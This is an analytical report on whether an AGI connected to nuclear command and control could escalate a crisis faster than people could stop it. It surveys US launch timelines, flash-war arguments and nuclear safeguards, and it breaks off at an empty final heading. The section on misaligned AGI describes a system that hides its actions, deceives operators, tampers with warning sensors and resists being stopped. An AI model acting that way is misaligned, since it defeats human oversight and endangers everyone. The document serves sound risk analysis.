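# Whether an AGI connected to nuclear command and control could act before people intervene, and what safeguards exist

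## How a nuclear launch is ordered and how long each step takes

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Experts dispute whether any present system qualifies. The question is whether an AGI with some connection to a state's nuclear forces could turn a crisis into nuclear use before people noticed and stopped it. No AGI is publicly known to be connected to a nuclear arsenal, so an answer has to start with states' current launch procedures and how many minutes they leave for anyone to object.

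Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, people, procedures and communication links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide what to do, and pass orders to its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that the American version has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Outsiders can describe only the American version in much detail. *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019) notes that the United States has released more doctrine, testimony and declassified documents on the subject than any other nuclear power, so almost all published timings are for the American system.

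### From a heat signal to a launch

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the fullest public account of the US launch sequence. It draws on interviews with Robert Kehler, a retired general who once headed US nuclear forces, and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff.

If an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) leaves a silo in Russia, infrared sensors on American satellites detect the heat of its exhaust almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room.

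Warning crews at NORAD and Strategic Command are the first people involved in the sequence. They judge whether the signal is a real attack and tell their commanders how confident they are. They have three minutes from the first sensor reports to give a preliminary answer. Crews check civilian and military launches around the world every day, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a 2018 article by Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a well-known critic of the system.

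Radar then provides a check on the satellite warning. Five radar sites, from Greenland to California, can detect an ICBM in mid-flight roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it was launched. The military calls this use of two types of sensor "dual phenomenology," according to the Congressional Research Service. Because the infrared satellites and the radars work by different physics, a fault or optical effect that triggers a false satellite warning should not also trigger a false radar warning. The president may order a launch on the satellite warning alone, without waiting for the radars.

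If the warning looks serious, duty officers are supposed to set up a telephone conference, bringing in advisers first and the president last. In a sudden, massive attack, they would probably connect the president straight away. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents over the decade before he wrote, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time, and on some occasions the president and the head of Strategic Command were the only people on the line. The absence of advisers does not limit the president's legal authority to order a launch, since the president may ask for advice but does not have to follow it. The Congressional Research Service states that neither the military nor Congress can overrule a presidential launch order, although an officer must refuse an illegal one.

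When a call turns to a nuclear strike, the Pentagon war room converts it into a formal decision conference. The commander of Strategic Command briefs the president on a short menu of prepared options. A military aide carries a copy of the menu in the briefcase known as the football. The president can also do nothing for the moment or ask for a strike that is not on the menu. Blair estimates that planners would need hours to days to prepare a new strike, while Knight-Boyle's interviewees thought that a small one could be ready fairly quickly but a large one could not.

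The president then reads a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", to the war room. The code proves the president's identity but, contrary to a common belief, does not launch anything. The war room turns the president's choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that the crews need, and sends it directly to missile control centres, submarines and bombers. The crews compare the message with codes in their own safes, unlock the weapons and fire. Locks and two-person rules guard this last stage. But a crew underground has almost no information about why the order came, as Knight-Boyle stresses, so it can confirm that the order is authentic but has no real way to judge whether it is lawful or sane. Any human judgement about the order itself therefore has to come from people higher in the chain of command, before the order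 reaches the crews.

### How many minutes

The outer limit is the flight time of the incoming missile. According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile would take around 30 minutes to arrive from Russian territory and might take half as long from a submarine close to the American coast. A missile from North Korea would take about 33 minutes to reach the East Coast, according to *'A House of Dynamite'* (2025), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's fact-checking guide to a film about such an attack.

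Within that limit, these are the published estimates for each step. Their sources include Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar at the Middlebury Institute, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

| Step | Published time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Almost at once (Knight-Boyle) |
| Warning crews give a first assessment | Within 3 minutes of the first reports (Blair) |
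| Radars confirm an ICBM | About 10 minutes after launch (Knight-Boyle) |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | As little as 30 seconds (Blair) |
| The president weighs the options and decides | Under 10 minutes (Congressional Research Service); 6 minutes or less (Blair); 2 to 3 minutes at best (Nuclear Threat Initiative) |
| The president proves identity | A few seconds (Blair) |
| The war room writes and sends the order | 1 minute (Knight-Boyle); a couple of minutes (Blair) |
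| Silo crews fire | Little more than 1 minute (Blair); 2 minutes (Knight-Boyle, Lewis) |
| Submarine crews fire | 12 minutes (Lewis); about 15 minutes (Knight-Boyle, Blair) |

The estimates in the table are less independent than their agreement suggests. Knight-Boyle takes the two-minute figure for silos, and in part the ten-minute figure for radars, from a timeline by Blair (2019) in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*. The estimate of under ten minutes for the president traces back to the Congressional Research Service, which attributes it to "some analysts". The table therefore contains perhaps two or three independent estimates, all from people outside government or retired from it.

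Analysts disagree most about decision time, the minutes leaders have between a credible warning and the last moment they could act on it. The highest estimates are at least three times the lowest, and much of the gap arises because analysts measure between different start and end points. Lewis subtracts the time the launch process takes from a 30-minute missile flight. This leaves at most 28 minutes if the president intends to launch silo missiles, or 18 for submarine missiles, but that time must cover detection and assessment as well as the decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts only the time left after officers have ruled out a false alarm and reserved enough time to launch the ICBMs.

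All these numbers are uncertain, as some rough arithmetic shows. A president who waited ten minutes for the radars and left four for sending and executing the order would still have 16 minutes of a half-hour flight. The president would have only six minutes, or two, if finding the president, connecting the call and briefing the options used up most of the rest, or if the missiles needed a wide margin to clear their silos before the warheads arrived. Both are plausible, but there is no firm public figure for either. An attacker might also use submarines to strike Washington in the first 15 minutes. By the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reckoning, a flight that short would leave the president no time unless the warning steps also became shorter.

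### The point of no return

A ballistic missile burns its engines only for the first part of its flight, then coasts through space on a path already fixed by its speed and direction. Knight-Boyle notes that nobody can recall or disarm an American ICBM or submarine missile after launch. Commanders can, however, turn bombers round until they release their weapons, and bombers need about eight hours to fly from their American bases to within reach of their targets.

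For silo missiles, the last practical chance to stop a launch comes some minutes before the engines ignite. The war room sends its message straight to the firing crews and senior commanders at the same time. Strategic Command could send a cancelling order, but Blair thinks it would almost certainly arrive too late. He estimates that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after the president gives the order. Submarines take longer to launch, and Blair says they would surface to confirm that the order was valid if nobody had raised the alert level beforehand.

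Anyone who wanted to stop a mistaken launch, whoever or whatever caused the mistake, would have to speak up during the conference with the president. After the conference, there are perhaps three or four minutes to discover the error, reach someone with the authority to cancel, and get a new message to the silos.

### Launch on warning and forces that can wait

Most of this hurry comes from the wish to be able to fire silo missiles before an enemy destroys them. The United States keeps 400 ICBMs in fixed silos that an adversary can target in advance, and any missiles still there when the warheads land may be destroyed. Launch on warning (American officials often prefer "launch under attack") means firing in retaliation after an attack is detected but before its warheads land. Cold War planners built the sequence above for this option because they wanted Moscow to believe that even a surprise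 attack would meet an immediate reply. The silo force stayed on high alert after the Cold War ended (National Security Archive, 2019).

A state has much more time to decide if it isn't trying to launch before incoming missiles land. If it is sure that it could carry out a second strike, meaning retaliation by forces that have survived a nuclear attack, it can wait to see whether the warning was real. The United States relies mainly on missile submarines on patrol for this, and Blair says they can wait months for orders.

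Analysts dispute how much pressure a president would feel to launch quickly. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that American policy lets a president "ride out" an attack and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. The Congressional Research Service reports that defenders of the present system also argue that a president and advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) opposes giving one person the decision but agrees that situations calling for an immediate launch are the exception.

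Blair replies that military staffs have never taken riding out an attack seriously as a way to operate, and that they rehearse a script in which everyone expects the president to authorise retaliation at once. Officers call this pressure "jamming". He quotes Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". According to Blair, exercises still worked this way in 2018, although President Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning. Blair was campaigning to abolish silo missiles, and outsiders cannot watch these exercises to check his account. But Butler had commanded these forces, and nothing in the formal policy contradicts him, because a president can have every right to wait even when surrounded by people who expect a decision in six minutes.

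A second problem with waiting is that submarines may survive a first strike while the people and radio links needed to command them do not. The Congressional Research Service considers damage to the command system a stronger reason to act quickly than damage to the weapons. The United States keeps airborne command posts to guard against this danger, and Blair would put protecting command links ahead of buying new missiles. Under one proposal, the president would decide during the attack but order the military to carry out the decision at a set later time. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it.

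All of this concerns retaliation. If a president wanted to use nuclear weapons first, no incoming warhead would set a deadline, and Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would have used the time to find out why the question was being asked. Time is short when leaders believe that missiles are already on their way, which may happen more often than it used to. Blair wrote that the growing number of missile tests around the world had several times led to presidents being told of a possible attack in progress, whereas even the famous Cold War false alarms in the United States had not reached the president.

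### Other nuclear states

Less information is public about other nuclear states. Wellerstein finds that nearly every nuclear state appears to give one leader the authority to order a launch. But War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, distinguishes presidential systems, where people treat the decision as one person's, from parliamentary governments, which expect it to be collective even where the prime minister could legally act alone. It places France and Russia closest to the American model, and the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan in the collective group.

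Russia faces time pressure most like that of the United States, since US missiles can reach it in under 30 minutes and it too has a large force of land-based missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff all have access to the codes, in a system meant to prevent one person from launching alone, but that it is unclear whether all three must take part. For China, the same group relies on a 2004 military text, which suggests that the Central Military Commission, or possibly just its chairman, holds the authority to order a launch. China officially says that it will not use nuclear weapons first, but that policy does not specify how quickly it would retaliate.

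The French president alone can give the order. France and the United Kingdom have no land-based missiles to lose and keep submarines at sea, so they lack the American reason to fire within minutes. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so missile flight times between them are far below half an hour. Wellerstein argues that the case for rapid decisions is strongest for states that might lose their weapons in a first strike or would have trouble detecting one, and that the problem cannot be dismissed for India and Pakistan. Such short flight times make collective decisions difficult, and there is no public evidence on how either government would handle this.

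### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Discussions of machines in this sequence use three terms for the human role. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) gives the usual definitions, taking the first from the US Department of Defense in 2012. A human is *in the loop* when the weapon requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets before it can engage them. An American ICBM, for example, stays in its silo until officers turn their keys. A human is *on the loop* when the system picks and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on US warships has an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles, and a sailor can halt it. Under *full automation*, people have no role after activation. The Israeli Harpy drone, once launched, circles an area and dives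 on any radar transmitter it finds.

The Department's legal category is broader. Its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists at the time, covers any weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) found the definition unchanged in the current version. The Phalanx in automatic mode and the Harpy both fit it, since neither needs a person to intervene, even if one may. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does. The American commitment to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons comes from separate nuclear policy.

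A change in doctrine or settings can also move a weapon from one of the three categories to another. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, some weapons now in service could run fully autonomously and operate under closer human control only because doctrine requires it.

Terms for human control are harder to apply to nuclear weapons because they were made for a single act of firing, while a nuclear launch is a chain of acts by different people in different places. The Arms Control Association notes that states have no agreed definitions of how AI may be used along that chain. A government could leave the president, the "biscuit" (the card with the president's authentication codes) and the silo crews as they are, let software take over the three-minute attack assessment at NORAD, and still truthfully say that a human ordered the launch.

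## The argument that an AI could escalate a crisis before people respond

The argument that an AI could take a crisis to nuclear use before people stopped it has four premises:

1. A capable AI has some connection to nuclear forces, or to other systems that affect decisions about them.
2. The AI takes an escalatory step or causes people to take one.
3. The step comes faster than people can notice it, understand it, decide what to do and stop it.
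4. Nobody can undo the step afterwards.

All four have to hold in the same crisis. Each also depends on where militaries install AI and how much they let it do.

Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*, warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controlled a weapon directly. A program that sorts satellite data for warning crews would be enough of a connection, but in most versions of the argument a government still has to install it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects that choice to depend mainly on how much a state trusts its second-strike capability. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike may accept risks from AI in its nuclear forces that a more confident state has little reason to take. Horowitz also notes that leaders generally want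 to keep their options open in a conflict, which is a reason to doubt that many would let a machine commit them to a course of action.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that even cautious leaders might automate their weapons. In its hypothetical example, officials believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, but that holding back carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. If they see defeat as the end of their state, they may accept the 10 per cent risk. The conclusion depends heavily on the 99 per cent figure. Few nuclear-armed governments could believe that they were almost certain to lose a war merely because they had automated less than a rival.

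An AI would take a wrong step only if it made an error or its aims differed from its owners'. A missile-warning algorithm might make errors because, as Horowitz points out, engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones to learn from. An adversary might also hack or fool it. A system can also escalate a crisis while working as designed. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes accidental escalation, such as a malfunction that fires a weapon, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state does what it meant to do without knowing that it has crossed an adversary's red line. In both cases, the machine's output leads to escalation only if no one checks it or the people checking it let it through.

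If an AI acts quickly within a slow procedure, people still have plenty of time to intervene. The argument that it could escalate a crisis before they respond therefore requires what engineers call tight coupling, in which one action directly causes the next with little slack for anyone to notice and step in. Horowitz and colleagues think that automation can increase this coupling. For a procedure to become that tightly coupled, a military would usually have to automate several neighbouring steps, or staff them with people who approve whatever reaches them.

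A missile in flight satisfies the last premise. Commanders can in principle reverse other steps, such as a raised alert or a drone attack, so whether those satisfy it depends on how an adversary interprets them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a remark by Meserole, in a discussion of AI in nuclear command, that an AI accident would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate if another country took it for aggression. History is somewhat more reassuring, since Horowitz and colleagues knew of no accidental war, although they found cases of unintended escalation. But that record comes from crises that moved at human speed, and proponents of the argument expect future ones to move faster.

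### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, has warned of a "flash war". In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he compared it to stock trading, where programs trade in milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes, such as the one in 2010. He thinks militaries have an incentive to move towards similar speeds, because a rival whose machines make bad decisions quickly may force everyone else to speed up.

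Two automated systems could escalate a crisis by reacting to each other in a loop. One side's system detects an attack, real or not, and responds according to its standing instructions. The other side's system detects that response and responds in turn, and the cycle repeats. Even if the loop starts with an error, both systems may work exactly as their owners intended after that. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which states program red lines into their drone forces, and each automated response to a breach crosses a deeper red line on the other side.

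In a hypothetical exchange where each reply takes one second and is twice as forceful as the one before, the tenth reply comes after ten seconds and is about a thousand times as forceful as the original provocation. If each reply is half as forceful as the one before, the tenth has about a thousandth of the original force. The danger therefore comes from the systems' instructions as much as from their speed, and fast systems ordered to respond below the level of the provocation would calm a clash quickly. The loop also needs automation on both sides. If one country requires an officer to approve each increase, the loop pauses until the officer decides, although the country may be under attack in the meantime.

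Hendrycks and colleagues apply the idea to nuclear weapons. They point to MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency program revealed by a leak in 2014. It would detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and it was suggested that it might later strike back without human involvement. In their fictional scenario, military leaders stress for years that a human must stay in the loop, but they gradually automate retaliation because a new technology has cut their warning time and they do not trust rivals to hold back. One system then mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates instantly. The other side's systems retaliate too, and the war ends before anyone works out how it began. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the stock-market comparison and describes the danger as especially severe where AI systems are linked to nuclear arsenals.

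More recent papers connect the danger to competition to build AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that military AI could shorten decision time and undermine hotlines between leaders, and that a race would leave governments less time to calm crises and negotiate limits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that states might delegate launch decisions to AI. It cites James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) for the precedent of the Soviet "dead hand" system and for the point that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote both papers, the two are closer to one developing argument than to independent assessments.

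### Four routes to nuclear use

These writers describe several different ways for a machine to bring about nuclear use, and speed matters differently in each.

In the launch-authority route, a government has given the machine the power to order or carry out a launch. The machine's speed matters directly here because no human decision comes between its mistake and the launch. This route also requires a government to delegate more authority than the other routes do.

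In the advice route, the machine shapes the warnings, assessments or options that a human leader uses to make a decision. The danger is that the leader has too little time to decide or relies on false information. Horowitz and colleagues emphasise automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. A machine can mislead leaders in this way even if it is slow. During the Cold War, the KGB developed a computer program, VRYAN, to show Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply it with information that matched what the leadership already believed, and its assessments then reinforced those beliefs.

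Conventional forces automated with AI might fight so quickly that a leader fears losing before there is time to think, and turns to nuclear weapons. Even if no machine makes a mistake, fear of a fast war could push a state towards launch on warning, as Horowitz argues, or towards giving officers advance permission to fire. Horowitz and colleagues also worry that an autonomous weapon might accidentally hit a conventional command system linked to the nuclear one. They see a possible benefit too. Because commercial robotics spreads easily, weaker states might close some of the conventional gap and rely less on nuclear weapons.

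A related fear is that AI will find hidden missiles and submarines. The 2019 paper explains why this would be very hard at sea, where an attacker would have to find, track and destroy every submarine at nearly the same time. But it acknowledges that a government could raise its alert level or delegate launch authority if it merely believed its forces were vulnerable.

In the intrusion route, the AI reaches nuclear systems, or deceives the people who run them, without having been given access. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that autonomous cyber tools might "stumble into" sensitive parts of an adversary's strategic networks during a crisis. They also describe how a third country could hack one side's autonomous weapons to widen a war between two others. An intruder could stay hidden inside a network for months and need speed only at the end, so defenders would have plenty of time to stop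 it but wouldn't know they needed to.

### The timing condition

People can stop an escalatory step only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop < time to the point of no return

Timing starts when the AI acts, for example by giving a false warning or sending an order. The numbers in this table are illustrative but close to American launch timings.

| | Machine holds launch authority | Machine advises, staff doubt it early | Machine advises, staff trust it |
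|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 20 seconds | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Understand | 90 seconds | 8 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Decide | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Stop | 60 seconds | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| **Total** | **3 minutes 20 seconds** | **12 minutes** | **15 minutes** |
| Time to the point of no return | 2 minutes | 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Result | Too late by 80 seconds | In time by 1 minute | Too late by 2 minutes |

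In the launch-authority case, the machine misreads a signal and sends a valid order to silo crews, who need two minutes to fire. Officers notice almost at once but take 90 seconds to establish that the order is a mistake. Even if they then decided instantly, they would be too late, because the other three steps take 2 minutes 50 seconds. If they stopped the launch before investigating, they could do so in 1 minute 50 seconds, with ten seconds to spare.

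Stopping a launch before confirming a suspicion has a drawback, however. Horowitz and colleagues describe an "always-never dilemma", in which nuclear forces must always be ready to fire on a real order and never fire on a false one. If any officer could stop a launch on suspicion alone, an enemy would try to create suspicion. A government could instead require a five-minute delay, which would move the point of no return to seven minutes and give people ample time to intervene. But a government that had automated its launches because it feared losing its missiles within minutes would be reluctant to add a delay.

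In the advice case, software misreads satellite data and reports an attack with high confidence. The warning staff take three minutes to assess the report, connecting and briefing the president takes four, and the president takes six to decide. In the table, the president's order is the point of no return because a cancelling message would probably reach the silos too late. No missile exists, so after about ten minutes the radars have still found nothing. Staff who doubted the report from the start recognise at once that it is false and interrupt the call at minute 12. Staff who trusted the report begin to doubt it only at minute 10 and need three more minutes to work out which system is wrong, by which time the president has given the order.

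The machine's computing speed makes little difference in the advice case. The result depends on when people begin to doubt the machine and how long the president is willing to wait. If the missiles had taken half an hour to arrive, the president might have been able to wait another ten minutes, which would have been enough even if the staff trusted the machine. If the software had merged satellite and radar data into a single assessment, the staff might never have seen that the two conflicted.

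Horowitz and colleagues think that a warning system would encourage less automation bias if it reported what its sensors had measured, such as a flash, instead of announcing a missile strike. Staff would then have to interpret the data themselves, so they could notice errors more easily but would take longer to understand a real attack. Horowitz also expects trust to change with experience. In an early "hype period", people think a technology works better than it does and look less carefully for errors, but they might later trust it too little.

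### A faulty system and a misaligned AGI

In one version of the argument, an ordinary system fails. In the other, a misaligned AGI, meaning one with aims its designers or users did not intend, escalates the crisis to pursue those aims.

Most of this literature is about ordinary failures of automated systems. The war in Hendrycks and colleagues' scenario starts with a malfunction, and Horowitz says his article is about algorithms for specific tasks, not AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list takeover by a misaligned AGI as a separate risk from nuclear instability, and Rendall and colleagues likewise separate losing control of AI from triggering a war. The distinction matters because false alarms and trading crashes support the claim that automated systems can fail quickly, but are poor evidence that a machine would choose to start a war.

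A misaligned AGI could make every step in the timing condition harder. It might conceal what it was doing, give operators a plausible false explanation, or interfere with their attempts to stop it. It might also gain access by hacking, without a government granting it. Checking satellite data against radar data protects well against a random fault, but less well against a system that can tamper with both.

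This version of the argument also assumes that the AGI has a motive to start a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the usual reasoning that a misaligned AGI may seek power because power is useful for most goals. A nuclear war would destroy many of the power stations and data centres that such a system would need, so a desire for power is not obviously a reason to start one. An AGI might gain more by threatening war or persuading people that war was close, and either could still lead to nuclear weapons being used by mistake.

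*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) considers whether smaller wars could make misaligned systems more dangerous. Armies short of time and staff might deploy less reliable AI and give it more power. Kempkey et al. call this the most speculative part of their analysis and note that commanders may still prefer predictable systems.

### Whether AI could add decision time

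Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation could also give leaders more time to decide by processing sensor data faster, reducing false alarms and carrying orders more quickly. Better information about an adversary's forces could reassure leaders that no surprise attack was under way. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) includes more accurate early warning among the arguments for nuclear automation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AI-assisted decisions might reduce the risk of war if the systems proved especially reliable or rational.

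Faster processing could save only a few minutes, at least in the United States. Satellites already detect launches almost instantly, so even an instant and perfect assessment would save only the three minutes that warning crews take. Sending the launch order faster might save another minute or two. That would still be a large improvement for a president with six minutes to decide.

Bigger gains would require detecting signs that an enemy was preparing to launch. Horowitz and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult for software. No data exist on what preparations for a surprise nuclear attack look like. A country preparing to strike first might also look much like one that feared a strike and was preparing to launch under attack.

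The time saved might not last, either. A footnote in the same source says that reacting faster may give one side more time but do harm when both sides do it, since each then has to plan for a quicker opponent. States also want different things from a warning system. The 2019 paper reports that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about false alarms. Tuning a system to suit that priority would usually mean accepting more false alarms. AI is therefore most likely to add decision time in a state that is confident it could retaliate after an attack, uses the software to check warnings, and gives the saved minutes to its leaders. A state that fears its weapons would be destroyed in an attack has more reason to use faster warning to fire sooner.

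### Whether physical steps set the pace

A share trade takes milliseconds, but launch crews and intercontinental missiles need minutes, which rules out a literal nuclear flash war with many rounds in a few seconds. The leaders of a country under attack by these missiles also have some time to think before impact, however fast the enemy's computers are.

People spend most of the time between a warning and a silo launch assessing, conferring and deciding. If a government automated all of that, only about two minutes of physical steps would remain. If two countries had done so, a false alarm could lead one to launch after two minutes. The other's satellites would detect the missiles almost at once, and it could launch its own two minutes later. Within about four minutes of the false alarm, both countries would have launched missiles they could not recall, long before the first warhead landed.

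This example depends on fast silo missiles and on automation in both countries. Submarines and bombers would leave people more time to stop an attack. If the second country still relied on people to make the decision, they would have most of a missile's flight time to decide how to respond, but they would already be facing a real attack.

A flash war is more plausible in cyberattacks and short-range drone battles, which have fewer physical limits, and it could then lead to a slower nuclear crisis. For example, an automated exchange of cyberattacks might damage a country's warning network within seconds, and its leaders would have to decide whether a first strike had begun. They would still have minutes or hours to avoid nuclear use.

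### Whether human judgement becomes more valuable

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes people more important in war. Georgia Tech's account of their work divides a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgement about which action best fits one's goals and values, and the action itself. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and clear judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars with AI to involve much uncertainty, controversy and friction within organisations. If they are right, militaries will need more people to argue over what the predictions mean, and war may not speed up as much as Scharre fears.

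However, human judgement can become more valuable without people having more time to use it. A president's judgement is already crucial during a launch conference, and the president may have only six minutes to decide. Goldfarb and Lindsay also warn that good data and clear judgement may be missing in war. This supports the concern about the advice route, because leaders could receive many easily produced predictions when they were least able to assess them.

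Their argument also concerns machine learning used for statistical prediction. An AGI could do much of the work that they reserve for people, including weighing options against a set of goals. People would still have to choose the goals, but if a government did that in peacetime and left the machine to apply them, nobody would be exercising judgement during the crisis.

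## What the design of launch systems puts in a machine's way

An AI that reacts in milliseconds would still have to get past codes, crews and locks to launch a missile and detonate its warhead. Engineers and officers built most of these barriers to guard against spies, mutinous crews, unreliable allies and lightning, long before AGI was a concern. The barriers are strong against a machine that tries to launch without permission, but much weaker against one that has permission or misleads the people who have it.

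### Codes, crews and coded locks

According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, the crews of American silo missiles and submarines must receive a launch code from outside before they can fire, and bomber crews need one to pre-arm their weapons. A forged order, whether written by a person or a program, should also fail authentication, when the crew checks it against the codes in its safes.

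Under the two-person rule, at least two screened and trained people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. Harold Hering, who trained for missile duty, told Radiolab (2017) that each officer decoded an incoming order separately before the two compared results, and that neither could launch alone. The crew has to act by hand, so even if a program wrote a perfect order, two people would still have to believe it was genuine before they launched.

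A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming or launching a weapon. Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher, lists enemy countries, terrorists and rogue or pressured American troops among the threats it guards against, but says the original worry was America's allies. In the early 1960s the United States kept many nuclear weapons on allied bases in Europe. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 in a memorandum headed "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO", a censored copy of which is transcribed in Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160*. American weapons still differ in which PALs they carry.

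Separate networks add protection, since a program cannot send commands to equipment it isn't connected to. In the United States, some of this separation came from rivalry between the armed services. Larsen (2020) describes how the Air Force and the Navy, despite presidential direction, built incompatible command systems that could reach only their own forces. The Pentagon began to connect these systems in the 1960s.

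Soviet engineers designed the launch system so that it was physically incapable of carrying out a launch order in peacetime, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. The country's leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels that could carry a launch order. An intruder in peacetime would therefore have had no channel for sending one. But the preliminary command did not launch anything, so leaders could issue it fairly readily in an emergency. The barrier would then have been gone during the kind of crisis in which a machine's speed would matter.

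### Safety devices inside the warhead

The last barriers are in the warhead. Designers enclose the parts needed for a nuclear detonation in a shield that blocks stray electricity. Switches called stronglinks control the entry of power through the shield. Each lets power through only when it receives its own pattern of long and short electrical pulses, and a wrong pattern locks it. A modern American weapon has two stronglinks. One responds to a signal of human intent, which the Department of Defense says the weapon cannot store and a person must enter. The other usually responds to sensors that detect the motion of a weapon on its way to a target. The weapon also needs parts called weaklinks to work, and these fail early in a fire or crash, leaving it inert.

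American rules require the chance of a premature detonation to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident. These are design requirements, since nobody could measure such small probabilities directly. The limits apply only before the weapon receives its enabling signals, so they offer no protection once a crew has carried out a launch order.

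Of the safeguards described in the official documents, the human-intent signal comes closest to a physical barrier against launch by a machine, but its main purpose is to distinguish a deliberate act from lightning or a short circuit. A government that decided to automate its weapons could also change who or what supplies the signal.

### A valid order based on false information

The table compares the barriers against three of the four routes to nuclear use. It leaves out the conventional-war route, in which a leader who is losing a fast war orders a nuclear strike. None of the barriers would stop that order, because the leader has the authority to give it.

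| Barrier | Machine has launch authority | Machine breaks in | Machine gives false advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication and launch codes | Little effect if the government has given it the codes | Strong | None |
| Two-person crews acting by hand | Strong, unless the government removes the crews | Strong, unless the crew accepts a false order | Very little, because the order is genuine |
| Coded locks (PALs) | Little effect if the government has given it the codes | Strong | None |
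| Separate networks | Little effect | Strong against remote access | None if the false report comes from inside the warning system |
| Warhead safety devices | Little effect after a proper launch | Strong against detonation without a launch | None |
| Waiting for a nuclear explosion before retaliating | Strong if the machine must also wait | Strong against false warnings | Strong against false warnings |

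Most of these barriers test whether an order comes from someone authorized to give it. If a president believes missiles are coming because of faulty software, the president's codes are still genuine, the message is authentic and the crews have every reason to obey. The safeguards then help the mistaken order get carried out, because they are also designed to ensure that a genuine order works.

The last barrier in the table is a check that an attack has actually happened. Podvig describes a Soviet procedure in which the General Staff, after receiving a warning and the preliminary command, would normally wait for sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before the leadership could order retaliation. A false satellite warning could not meet that condition. Many missiles might be lost before the order came, but Soviet planners accepted that risk because they thought enough would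 survive.

Unlike some other Soviet witnesses, Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, said in 1992 that the aim was to fire as soon as sensors detected an enemy launch. His interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. Korobushin said that radars would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, that an order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and that missiles could be ready in 60 seconds. On those figures, leaders could have deliberated for ten minutes and still launched nearly three minutes before impact. The two accounts may be compatible, since Podvig agrees that the system technically allowed launch on warning but thinks leaders would have regarded it as extremely risky. He adds that since 2020 Russian doctrine has explicitly mentioned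 nuclear use in response to reliable data about a missile launch, although he doubts that this has replaced the older approach.

### Always and never

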